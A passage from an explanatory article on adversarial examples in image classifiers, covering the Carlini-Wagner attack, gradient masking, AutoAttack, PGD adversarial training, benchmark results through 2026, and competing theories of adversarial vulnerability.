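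Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the penalty and found that the choice changed the quality of the results by up to a factor of three. For each image, they tried 20 values of the penalty's weight, c, and took 10,000 gradient steps for each value. That makes 200,000 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM. The extra computation finds very small perturbations. In one extreme case on ImageNet, changing only the lowest bit of each pixel fooled Inception v3.

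### Gradient masking

Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test a defence called defensive distillation. The defender trains a network with a smoothed softmax, which divides the scores by a constant, and then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities. Distillation cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attack succeeded on 100% of the images, which showed that the second network still had adversarial examples that the earlier attacks had missed.

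The defence had masked the gradient, so that it no longer led to the examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how easily it can happen. The gradient of the usual loss is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + the sum of pᵢ ∇zᵢ over the other classes,

where z stands for the scores, p for the probabilities and y for the correct class. If p_y is almost 1, every coefficient is almost 0.

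Multiplying all the scores by a large number can cause this. In the cat-and-dog classifier, the image (0.6, 0.4) has a score of 0.2. If the weights are 1,000 times as large, the score is 200 and the probability of the wrong class is about 10⁻⁸⁷. That is too small for the 32-bit numbers networks commonly use, so the computer stores it as zero, which makes the gradient zero too. FGSM and PGD then leave the image unchanged. But the classifier makes the same predictions as before, and its boundary is still only 0.04 from the image.

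Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, so PGD was ineffective. When they divided the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, PGD worked and the measured robustness dropped sharply.

Masking has recurred in other forms. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint that reviews the literature on testing, cites work by Athalye and colleagues that broke seven defences from a single conference in 2018. It also cites two findings from 2025. Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at certain training settings. Kassis and colleagues found that diffusion-based purification, which cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it, loses its apparent robustness when the attacker computes the gradients correctly.

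A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust. The accuracy under an attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may fool the model more often. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower limit. Some defences, including randomised smoothing, come with such a proof, but in 2020 Croce and Hein judged them not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for large perturbations.

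### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020 so many defences had failed that it was hard to tell which ones worked. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow existing testing guidelines could get misleading results. They blamed the need to tune an attack for each new defence, so they designed a test that requires no tuning.

Auto-PGD (APGD) changes how PGD chooses its step size. With a fixed step size, the loss soon stops rising and further iterations achieve little. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations, which are 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-iteration run. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check have raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far. It does the same if it did not halve the step size at the last check and the best loss has not improved since.

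They then replaced the loss that masking had defeated. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

−(score of y − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the correct class has a score of 5 and the next two have 4 and 1, the DLR is −1/4. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 leaves it at −1/4, so rescaling them cannot hide a defence's gradient. The DLR becomes positive only when the prediction is wrong.

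Both changes strengthened the attack. Across 43 models, the best fixed-step version of PGD with the ordinary loss reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%. APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 48.53% in the same number of steps.

AutoAttack combines APGD with two existing attacks that work differently:

| Attack | Method |
|---|---|
| APGD-CE | APGD on the ordinary (cross-entropy) loss |
| APGD-DLR | APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn |
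| FAB | A search for the smallest successful change, also aimed at nine wrong classes in turn |
| Square Attack | A random search with up to 5,000 queries that uses only the model's outputs |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. One of them, Square Attack, is included partly as a safeguard because it doesn't use the gradient, so masking the gradient cannot stop it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. Talluri cites a later attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

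*RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The leaderboard listed more than 120 defences by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). For each defence, it gives the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy found with any attack.

### Training as a minimum over a maximum

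The same search that tests a model can also train it. Mądry and colleagues state the goal of adversarial training as a single problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker looks for the inner maximum, which is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause for an image, given the current weights θ. The defender solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the inner maximum is low enough for an image, no perturbation within the budget can change its prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee depends on finding the true maximum.

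In practice, each round of training has two stages. First, PGD perturbs a batch of images while the weights are held fixed. Then the optimiser takes one ordinary training step on the perturbed images, updating the weights to lower the loss while the perturbations are held fixed.

Danskin's theorem justifies the second stage, even though the worst perturbation changes when the weights do. If the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum, moving the weights against the gradient of the loss at that point can lower the maximum. Neither condition strictly holds, since ReLU networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Even so, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

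Training against seven-step PGD takes eight gradient computations per batch instead of one. It also needs large networks, because a boundary that separates the training images and stays outside a box of width 2ε around each one is more complicated than a boundary that only separates the images. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image, even though ordinary training had worked on them.

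### Why training on single steps can fail

Adversarial training with FGSM replaces the inner maximum with the loss at one point, so training can lower the loss at that point without lowering the maximum.

The two-pixel classifier shows what can result. With two classes, its loss is 0.34 on the original image, 0.29 on the FGSM image and 0.85 at the worst point in the budget. Because FGSM lowers the loss, the classifier appears perfectly robust when tested with it, and further training on FGSM images would probably do little to change the classifier. PGD finds the error in five steps.

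Networks trained on FGSM images can learn to resist FGSM while remaining vulnerable to stronger attacks. They can do this by curving the loss surface near the training images, so that a single step along the gradient leads to a harmless image. Label leaking, in which a network infers the correct label from the perturbation, adds to the problem. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images with a large perturbation budget classified clean images poorly and had no robustness against PGD. With a small budget, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD, so single-step training is more reasonable.

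Testing with FGSM alone can hide the failure. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

### The first results of PGD training

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using seven PGD steps of 2/255. They then attacked it in several ways:

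| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The same architecture reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training. Examples made on an ordinarily trained copy hardly affected the robust network, so the directions that still fooled it were mostly different from those that fool ordinary networks. Its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 45.8% as the attack grew stronger, so a robust accuracy figure means little without the name of the attack.

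The results on MNIST were much better. With a budget of 0.3, the network correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits and 89.3% of digits altered by the strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust networks "may be within current reach". They published their networks and invited others to break them.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in July 2026. The best of them, judged by accuracy under AutoAttack, are as follows:

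| Images and max-norm budget | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 points since 2017, even though the newer figure comes from AutoAttack, a harder test than the earlier 20 steps of PGD. Still, an attacker limited to changes of at most 8/255 can fool the best listed model on one test image in four. The ImageNet budget is half as large, so its result isn't directly comparable.

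All three models come from a single 2024 paper by Amini and colleagues, who modified networks after adversarial training, and Bunzel notes that no model on the leaderboard is newer than 2024. More recent work confirms the level on ImageNet. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, checked four robust classifiers on 1,000 random validation images before comparing them with people:

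| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

With 1,000 images, these accuracies have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Each is only two to four points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so there is little sign of the gradient masking that Croce and Hein found in many defences in 2020. All four networks were trained on images perturbed with just three PGD steps.

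### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not how well a similar model would do without adversarial training. Bunzel compared robust models with the best ordinary model on each dataset, and also with an ordinary model of the same architecture, or a closely related one if there was no published result for the same one. The figures are averages over all robust models in each group, and the gaps are in percentage points.

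| Images and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, max norm of 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, max norm of 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, max norm of 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.5 | 17.5 |

The matched gap is the better estimate of how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy on clean images, because the best ordinary models often have newer architectures or more training data. It is most reliable for ImageNet, where Bunzel found an exact match for all 30 models. Across the four groups, about half of the matches are approximate, and the reference accuracies come from different training procedures.

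The averages also include many old models. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The most robust models still have lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary ones, by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. Someone who expects no attacks loses accuracy without any benefit. Under attack, the difference is very large, because ordinary networks classify almost no images correctly at these perturbation budgets. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 that classified 82.17% of clean images correctly, but only 0.31% under attack.

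### An alternative without adversarial examples

Adversarial training has also come to require a great deal of computing power. Habibi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model using 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson's team argued that more computing power alone is unlikely to bring the models up to human robustness.

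Habibi and colleagues propose a method that uses no adversarial examples in training. They replace a network's usual units with oscillators, which are points that move around a circle and pull on their neighbours. They hope that if a perturbation disturbs an oscillator, its neighbours will pull it back. The network first learns, without labels, to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then trains on labelled images.

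The oscillators start in random positions, so the same image gives slightly different outputs and gradients each time. An attacker who uses a single gradient may be following noise. Habibi and colleagues therefore used a version of AutoAttack for random models, which averages the gradient over 20 runs. They report these results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
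| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack for random models | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

The AutoAttack figure is an average over five trained models. The test differs from the one used for the RobustBench leaderboard, and Habibi and colleagues do not treat the two as equivalent, though the figure is slightly better than the leaderboard's top score. Their closest comparison is with diffusion-based purification, which scored 71.29% under the same kind of test and is one of a class of defences that Kassis and colleagues later broke.

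The last row of the table suggests gradient masking, because perturbations computed on an unrelated, ordinary network fooled the model more often than perturbations computed on the model itself. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could use the same transferred perturbations, so the attacks with access to the gradient must have missed some adversarial examples. The model loses 16 points to the transfer attack, whereas the network Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 lost only about one point to a similar attack. Habibi and colleagues take it as a good sign that Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did worse than the attacks that do, since the reverse would suggest masking.

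The oscillators do seem to have some effect. An ordinary ResNet-50 with the same pretraining had a robust accuracy of 0.17%, while the oscillator network without the pretraining reached 64.98%. But the effect is fragile. When each oscillator moved in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues have not tested the method on ImageNet, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower robust accuracy further. Their evidence supports a robust accuracy of at most 70.59% on CIFAR-10, which is below that of the best adversarially trained models.

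## 2016 to 2026: rival explanations of why adversarial directions exist

The square-root law does not explain why the shortest distance to the boundary is so small. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to linearity combined with a large number of pixels. Other researchers have since attributed it to the tilt of the boundary, the patterns that networks learn from photographs, the geometry of high-dimensional space, or the vast range of inputs that a network assigns to a class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that the field still has no consensus.

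### More pixels, same vulnerability

Tanay and Griffin objected to the linear explanation, arguing that additional pixels help the attacker but also raise the score the attacker has to overcome. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the score and the change the attacker makes to it both grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so their ratio stays the same.

They tested this with a linear SVM that separated 3s from 7s, first at 28 by 28 pixels and then with the digits enlarged to 200 by 200. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling the SVM on 99% of the test digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both work out to about 0.16 per pixel, so having 51 times as many pixels did not make the perturbation fainter.

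An enlarged digit has more pixels but hardly any new detail, so this test doesn't settle what happens when a larger photograph contains detail that a smaller one lacks. It does show that the number of pixels is not enough by itself.

Tanay and Griffin also doubted that linear classifiers and deep networks fail in the same way. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are easy to see and look roughly like the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. The perturbation that made GoogLeNet misclassify a panda was invisible in the photo and looked like noise when viewed on its own.

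### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, which they call boundary tilting, starts from the fact that the images in a dataset fill only a small part of pixel space. In a simplified picture, the images lie on a sheet of paper, with cats on the left half and dogs on the right, and the classifier's boundary is a flat board that cuts through the sheet along the middle line. If the board stands upright, a cat has to travel all the way to the middle line to reach it. If the board leans over until it almost touches the cats, it still cuts the sheet along the same line, so it classifies every point on the paper as before, but a cat can now reach it by moving a short way off the paper.

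Real data have some thickness, so tilting changes a few labels. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 along the sheet and 0.001 perpendicular to it. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels, so test accuracy would barely change, but the typical distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth of what it was.

Their toy case has two classes of 100 by 100 images. The left half of every image is random static, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class ignores the left half and gives every pixel in the right half the same weight. The smallest change that reaches the boundary turns the whole right half mid-grey, an L2 change of 0.5 × √5,000, or about 35. The result looks halfway between the classes to a person too. This classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs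 but no adversarial examples, so linearity and high dimension aren't sufficient to produce them.

They then replaced 5% of the images with pure static and kept the labels. Nobody can do better than guess the class of such an image, so the lowest possible error rate is 2.5%. They trained one SVM that allowed errors on the training images (a soft margin) and one that did not (a hard margin). The angle in the table is between the SVM's weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. The distances follow from the angles if the boundary passes midway between those averages.

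| | Soft margin | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 2.2% | 0% |
| Angle | 3° | 87° |
| L2 distance from a class's average image to the boundary | about 34 | about 1.6 |

The hard-margin SVM separated the static images by finding a direction in which they happened to differ and tilting its boundary in that direction. This also brought the boundary close to all the other images. A distance of 1.6 corresponds to a typical change of about four 8-bit units per pixel. The perturbations were barely visible and looked like noise, as GoogLeNet's did.

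Tanay and Griffin found a similar pattern with real digits. As they weakened the regularisation of their SVM for 3s and 7s, its angle rose from 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at an intermediate angle. Leaning made the classifier more accurate until it reached that angle, after which it was only overfitting. They suggested that a nonlinear version of this overfitting makes deep networks vulnerable and that better regularisation might therefore fix the problem, though they did not know how to regularise deep networks effectively.

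Three findings cast doubt on the part about overfitting. Networks trained on separate halves of MNIST share many adversarial examples, which quirks of one training set can't explain. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, whereas a cure for overfitting should raise it. And in Tanay and Griffin's own experiments, rescaling the pixels so that each varied equally cut the SVM's test error to 1.2% even though its angle was 86°, so a boundary can apparently lean a long way and still classify new images well.

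The dimpled manifold model, which Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed in 2021, also treats natural images as lying on a thin sheet, but its decision boundary bends rather than tilts. In their account, training first draws the boundary close to the sheet, then makes shallow dents in it so that each training image is on the correct side. The shortest path across the boundary is therefore almost perpendicular to the sheet. Adversarial examples also exist on the sheet itself, as Salvatore and colleagues note, citing 2019 work by Stutz and colleagues. Any account of this kind has difficulty explaining those examples.

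### Counting the linear pieces

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an exact way to measure whether networks are as linear as Goodfellow and colleagues supposed. A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its units switches on or off. Along a straight line through pixel space, the input to each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once, at a point given by a simple equation. These crossings divide the line into pieces, and repeating the calculation within each piece for every later layer divides the line into segments on which the whole network is linear.

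Three convolutional networks averaged about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 linear pieces along lines from a completely black image to a CIFAR-10 photograph.

To test the linear explanation, Sotoudeh and Thakur took test images that FGSM had turned into adversarial examples and compared the line from each image to its adversarial version with a line in a random direction. If the network were strictly linear around the image, the whole FGSM line would lie in one linear piece. Instead, it crossed many pieces, usually more than the random line did. The table gives the number of pieces per unit of length along the FGSM line, divided by the number along the random line. DiffAI is a training method designed to make networks provably robust.

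| Training | Median ratio | Middle half of the ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 0.99 to 1.76 |
| PGD | 1.22 | 0.97 to 1.51 |
| DiffAI | 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.38 |

The explanation could still hold across many pieces if their gradients were nearly the same, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the pieces along the path. They differed by more than 250% on average.

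This refutes the claim that the gradient stays roughly constant between an image and its adversarial version. The step still works, however, since FGSM changed the prediction for every image in the comparison. The two findings are compatible because the rise in the loss depends only on the part of the gradient that points along the step. For a CIFAR-10 image, a random error 2.5 times as long as the gradient would typically have a component along the gradient of only about 5% of the gradient's length. Adding this error would make the new gradient look almost unrelated to the old one, but the loss would still rise along the old gradient's direction. Errors in a real network aren't random, so this calculation shows only that a large change in the gradient need not stop the step from working.

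Robust networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones over the same distance. This fits poorly with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and it agrees with Paiton and colleagues' finding that adversarial training flattens the boundary. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness reduces the number of pieces, or something else causes both.

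### Useful but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial directions exist because networks learn patterns in photographs that people can't see and that a small perturbation can reverse. These patterns predict the class well, even in new photographs, and training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them. An adversarial perturbation then works by adding a pattern that really does predict the wrong class.

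Their best-known experiment tests this. They perturbed each photograph in a training set until an ordinary network gave it a different label, such as "cat" for a dog, and then relabeled the photograph to match. To a person, the dog still looked like a dog. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It did far better than chance. Since the visible contents of the training images didn't match their labels, the network seems to have learned about real cats from the perturbations.

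The journal *Distill* published a set of replies the same year. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful, which suggests that some adversarial examples are just errors. Wallace trained a network on unaltered images that another model had misclassified, using that model's wrong labels, and it also did better than chance on the test set. A model's mistakes evidently carry information about what it has learned, so the success of the experiment with perturbed images doesn't prove that the perturbations contain features of the natural world.

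Jetley, Lord and Torr had reached a related conclusion in 2018, in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* They found that networks are most vulnerable along the same directions in pixel space that they use to tell classes apart. Within the subspaces these directions span, accuracy and vulnerability were closely linked.

Networks' reliance on fragile features would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because different networks can learn the same features from different photographs. It would also explain why adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images, since a network that doesn't use these features loses some useful evidence.

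### Errors on a sphere

Geometric explanations address whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples, however it was trained. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), Gilmer and colleagues were the first to attempt such an explanation, by studying points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space.

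Suppose a classifier has to tell which of two spheres a point is on, where the spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. It misclassifies one in a million points on the inner sphere. These mistakes are as far as possible from the other points when they form a single round cap. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface is close to any given equator, and a coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. The cap starts 4.75 times that far from the equator, so a typical point is about 0.21 from a mistake, which is less than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres. To keep mistakes at least 0.3 from a typical point, the classifier would have to be wrong on fewer than one point in 100 billion.

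These mistakes lie on the inner sphere, among the data, so the argument doesn't depend on a boundary tilted relative to a thin sheet of data. The general principle, called concentration of measure, is that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly every point is close to any set that takes up a reasonable share of the space.

Mahloujifar and colleagues extended this reasoning to other distributions with strong enough concentration. For these distributions, if a classifier has any region of error, most correctly classified points will be near it.

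Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem that applies even to perfect classifiers. Suppose the images of a class lie in the cube of all images with d pixel values between 0 and 1, and their probability density is nowhere greater than U. Suppose also that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube's volume to that class. Then the probability that a random image of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε is at least

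1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

For a class that fills the cube evenly, U is 1, so with ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.3% in any number of dimensions. For a 224 by 224 colour image, an L2 distance of 1 means a typical change of 0.0026 per pixel value, which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit file can store.

### Do photographs fit the theorems?

A class with U = 1 would consist almost entirely of images of static. Photographs occupy a much smaller part of the cube, and a class that occupies a tiny volume must have a very high density somewhere. If the volume shrinks exponentially as d grows, U grows exponentially and the guarantee can become useless. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class shrinks in this way. This condition is also sufficient if the classes are far enough apart.

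Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube real classes occupy. For each class, they made at least 30,000 images by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals, then found the smallest box that contained these images and lined up with their main directions of variation. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λd). For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. For photographs of food, it rose from 0.82 to 2.27.

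With λ = 2.91, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the typical change to a pixel value exceeds √(2.91/π), or 0.96, which is nearly the difference between black and white. The true λ may be lower, because the seed collection has only 300 originals per class, and altered copies of so few pictures may take up less space than the class really does. But λ would have to be below about 0.0003 for the theorem to cover even the larger perturbations that work in practice. The inevitability theorems therefore don't explain why classifiers of photographs are vulnerable or rule out a robust one.

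### Image size in the 2026 experiments

Since the theorems didn't apply, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the effect of image size directly. They used the seed and food photographs and a collection of AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to sort by which generator made them. Starting from large originals, they made versions between 64 and 400 pixels on a side. They trained 192 networks, each at one size, using four architectures, with and without defences. For each network they found the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

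Even for the most robust network at each size, this figure fell as the images grew. From the smallest size to the largest, it fell about sixfold for the food images and more than twentyfold for the generated images. The table gives it as a typical change per pixel value, in 8-bit units, and as a total L2 length.

| Image side | Food, change per value | Food, L2 length | Generated, change per value | Generated, L2 length |
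|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 128 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

As images get larger, the change an adversarial perturbation makes to each pixel value can shrink, but its L2 length does not. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged digits, the change per value stayed the same and the L2 length grew with the side of the image. In the theorem for evenly spread classes, the L2 length stays the same, so the change per value shrinks. The results for the food photographs fall between these two patterns, and those for the generated pictures are close to the second.

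The photographs may have given a different result from the enlarged digits partly because a larger photograph contains finer detail, which a network can learn to depend on. The effect was strongest for the generated pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the classifier probably relies on weaker cues in these pictures, which would fit the account based on fragile features. They leave open whether the effect comes from geometry combined with the data or from the networks' architecture.

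They also prove that, for evenly spread data, aiming at a chosen class that fills at least a share V of the cube adds only about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the L2 distance. With 1,000 classes of equal volume, that is about 1.5 for images of any size. Photographs don't meet these assumptions either, but in the experiments the additional mean squared change also shrank as the images grew.

### Networks that have learned nothing

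Overfitting and fragile features both depend on training data, but Bubeck and colleagues proved in 2021 that one gradient step can change the output of an untrained two-layer network with random weights. According to *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025), Bartlett and colleagues extended this result to deeper networks in which no layer is exponentially wider than another, and Montanari and Wu removed that condition.

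Daniely's contribution is a simpler proof that also covers convolutional networks, although it shows only that adversarial examples exist and gives no way of finding them. The argument is easiest to follow when each unit's function is odd, so that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output:

1. The random weights of the first layer have no preferred direction. Asking whether a random network has an adversarial example near a given image is therefore the same as asking whether a given network has one near a randomly rotated image.
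2. Because the units are odd, the network's output is positive for half of the rotated images and negative for the other half, ignoring ties at zero.
3. By concentration of measure, nearly every rotated image is close to the half with the opposite sign.

For a fully connected network with 150,528 inputs, the theorem guarantees at least a 90% chance that a perturbation of 2.5% of the image's length is enough. For a convolutional network, the guarantee depends on how many values the image has at each position, and the three in a colour photograph are too few for a useful guarantee.

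The proofs show that a network can have adversarial examples without having learned anything, but not that trained networks have them for the same reason. The perturbations in the proofs are on the order of 1/√d of the image's Euclidean length, where d is the number of pixel values. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that is 0.26%, and DeepFool's average perturbations for trained ImageNet networks were similar in size. But on MNIST, where 1/√d is 3.6%, the average perturbation for LeNet was more than five times as large, so training and data matter too.

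### Exponential misalignment

Most of these accounts concern the boundary near an image, but Salvatore and colleagues study the whole set of inputs that a network assigns to a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as all the inputs it classifies as "cat" with a probability above 90%. To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat" until it passes 90%.

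They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal directions, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

With equal variance in three directions and none in the others, the ratio is 3. With variances of 100, 1 and 1, it is 1.04, because one direction has almost all the variance. The table gives the ratio for ordinary photographs of a class and for the inputs that a network assigns to a class. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text, so the researchers used a similarity threshold instead of a probability.

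| Network and images | Ratio for photographs | Ratio for the network's inputs | Dimensions of pixel space |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | about 10 | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | about 20 | over 130,000 | 150,528 |
| CLIP, photographs of scenes | about 20 | over 135,000 | 150,528 |

CLIP gave about the same result for a string of meaningless letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 dimensions for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the network's inputs.

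Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment. They argue that a set that extends in nearly every direction must come close to every image, including those of other classes. To illustrate, they calculate the expected squared distance from a random point to an ellipsoid in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. It falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's own dimension rises from low to full.

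The calculation reproduces the trend but not the size of the effect. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, but a perturbation of 0.25 fooled Paiton and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network on nearly every image, so something else must also bring the boundary closer.

The theory also predicts that robust networks have lower-dimensional sets, and Salvatore and colleagues found this across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The ratio fell from about 3,060 for an ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, still far above the 10 for photographs. Most samples looked like static, but a network with a robust accuracy of 71% produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer for classes with ratios between 80 and 140. ImageNet networks showed a similar trend. Salvatore and colleagues see this as a problem for the fragile-features account, because the robust networks had contracted the whole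 set instead of only ignoring some patterns.

The sampling method makes the correlation less informative than it seems. Every sample starts as random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change makes the network confident, the finished samples are still mostly noise and the ratio stays close to 3,072. A robust network requires a larger change, which leaves less of the original noise. A high ratio may therefore be another measure of how easily the network is fooled, starting from noise instead of a photograph, rather than a separate cause of its vulnerability. The comparison with people is also incomplete. People can recognise a cat under moderate noise, so the set of images they would call cats includes more than clean photographs.

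### Where the predictions differ

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but each makes at least one prediction that the others don't require:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Excessive linearity | Less linear networks are harder to fool |
| Tilting through overfitting | The right regularisation improves clean and robust accuracy together |
| Useful but fragile features | A new network can learn the real classes from adversarial perturbations alone |
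| Concentration of measure | If the classes are spread out enough, no architecture or training method can prevent adversarial examples |
| Exponential misalignment | Shrinking the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class makes it robust |

The evidence on linearity is mixed. The radial basis function network of 2014 was less linear and far less confident in its mistakes, but the robust networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur tested were more linear than ordinary ones. The prediction about exponential misalignment still needs a direct test. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its sets, and doing so without adversarial examples could help separate cause from correlation.

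The boundary-tilting and fragile-feature explanations overlap. A fragile feature is a direction in which photographs differ only slightly, but in a way that helps predict their class. If a classifier uses that feature, its boundary has to tilt in that direction, which brings it close to the images. The explanations differ on whether this tilt improves accuracy on new photographs. If it does, regularisation that straightens the boundary will reduce accuracy, as adversarial training has so far.

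## 2019 to 2026: what random noise tests reveal and miss

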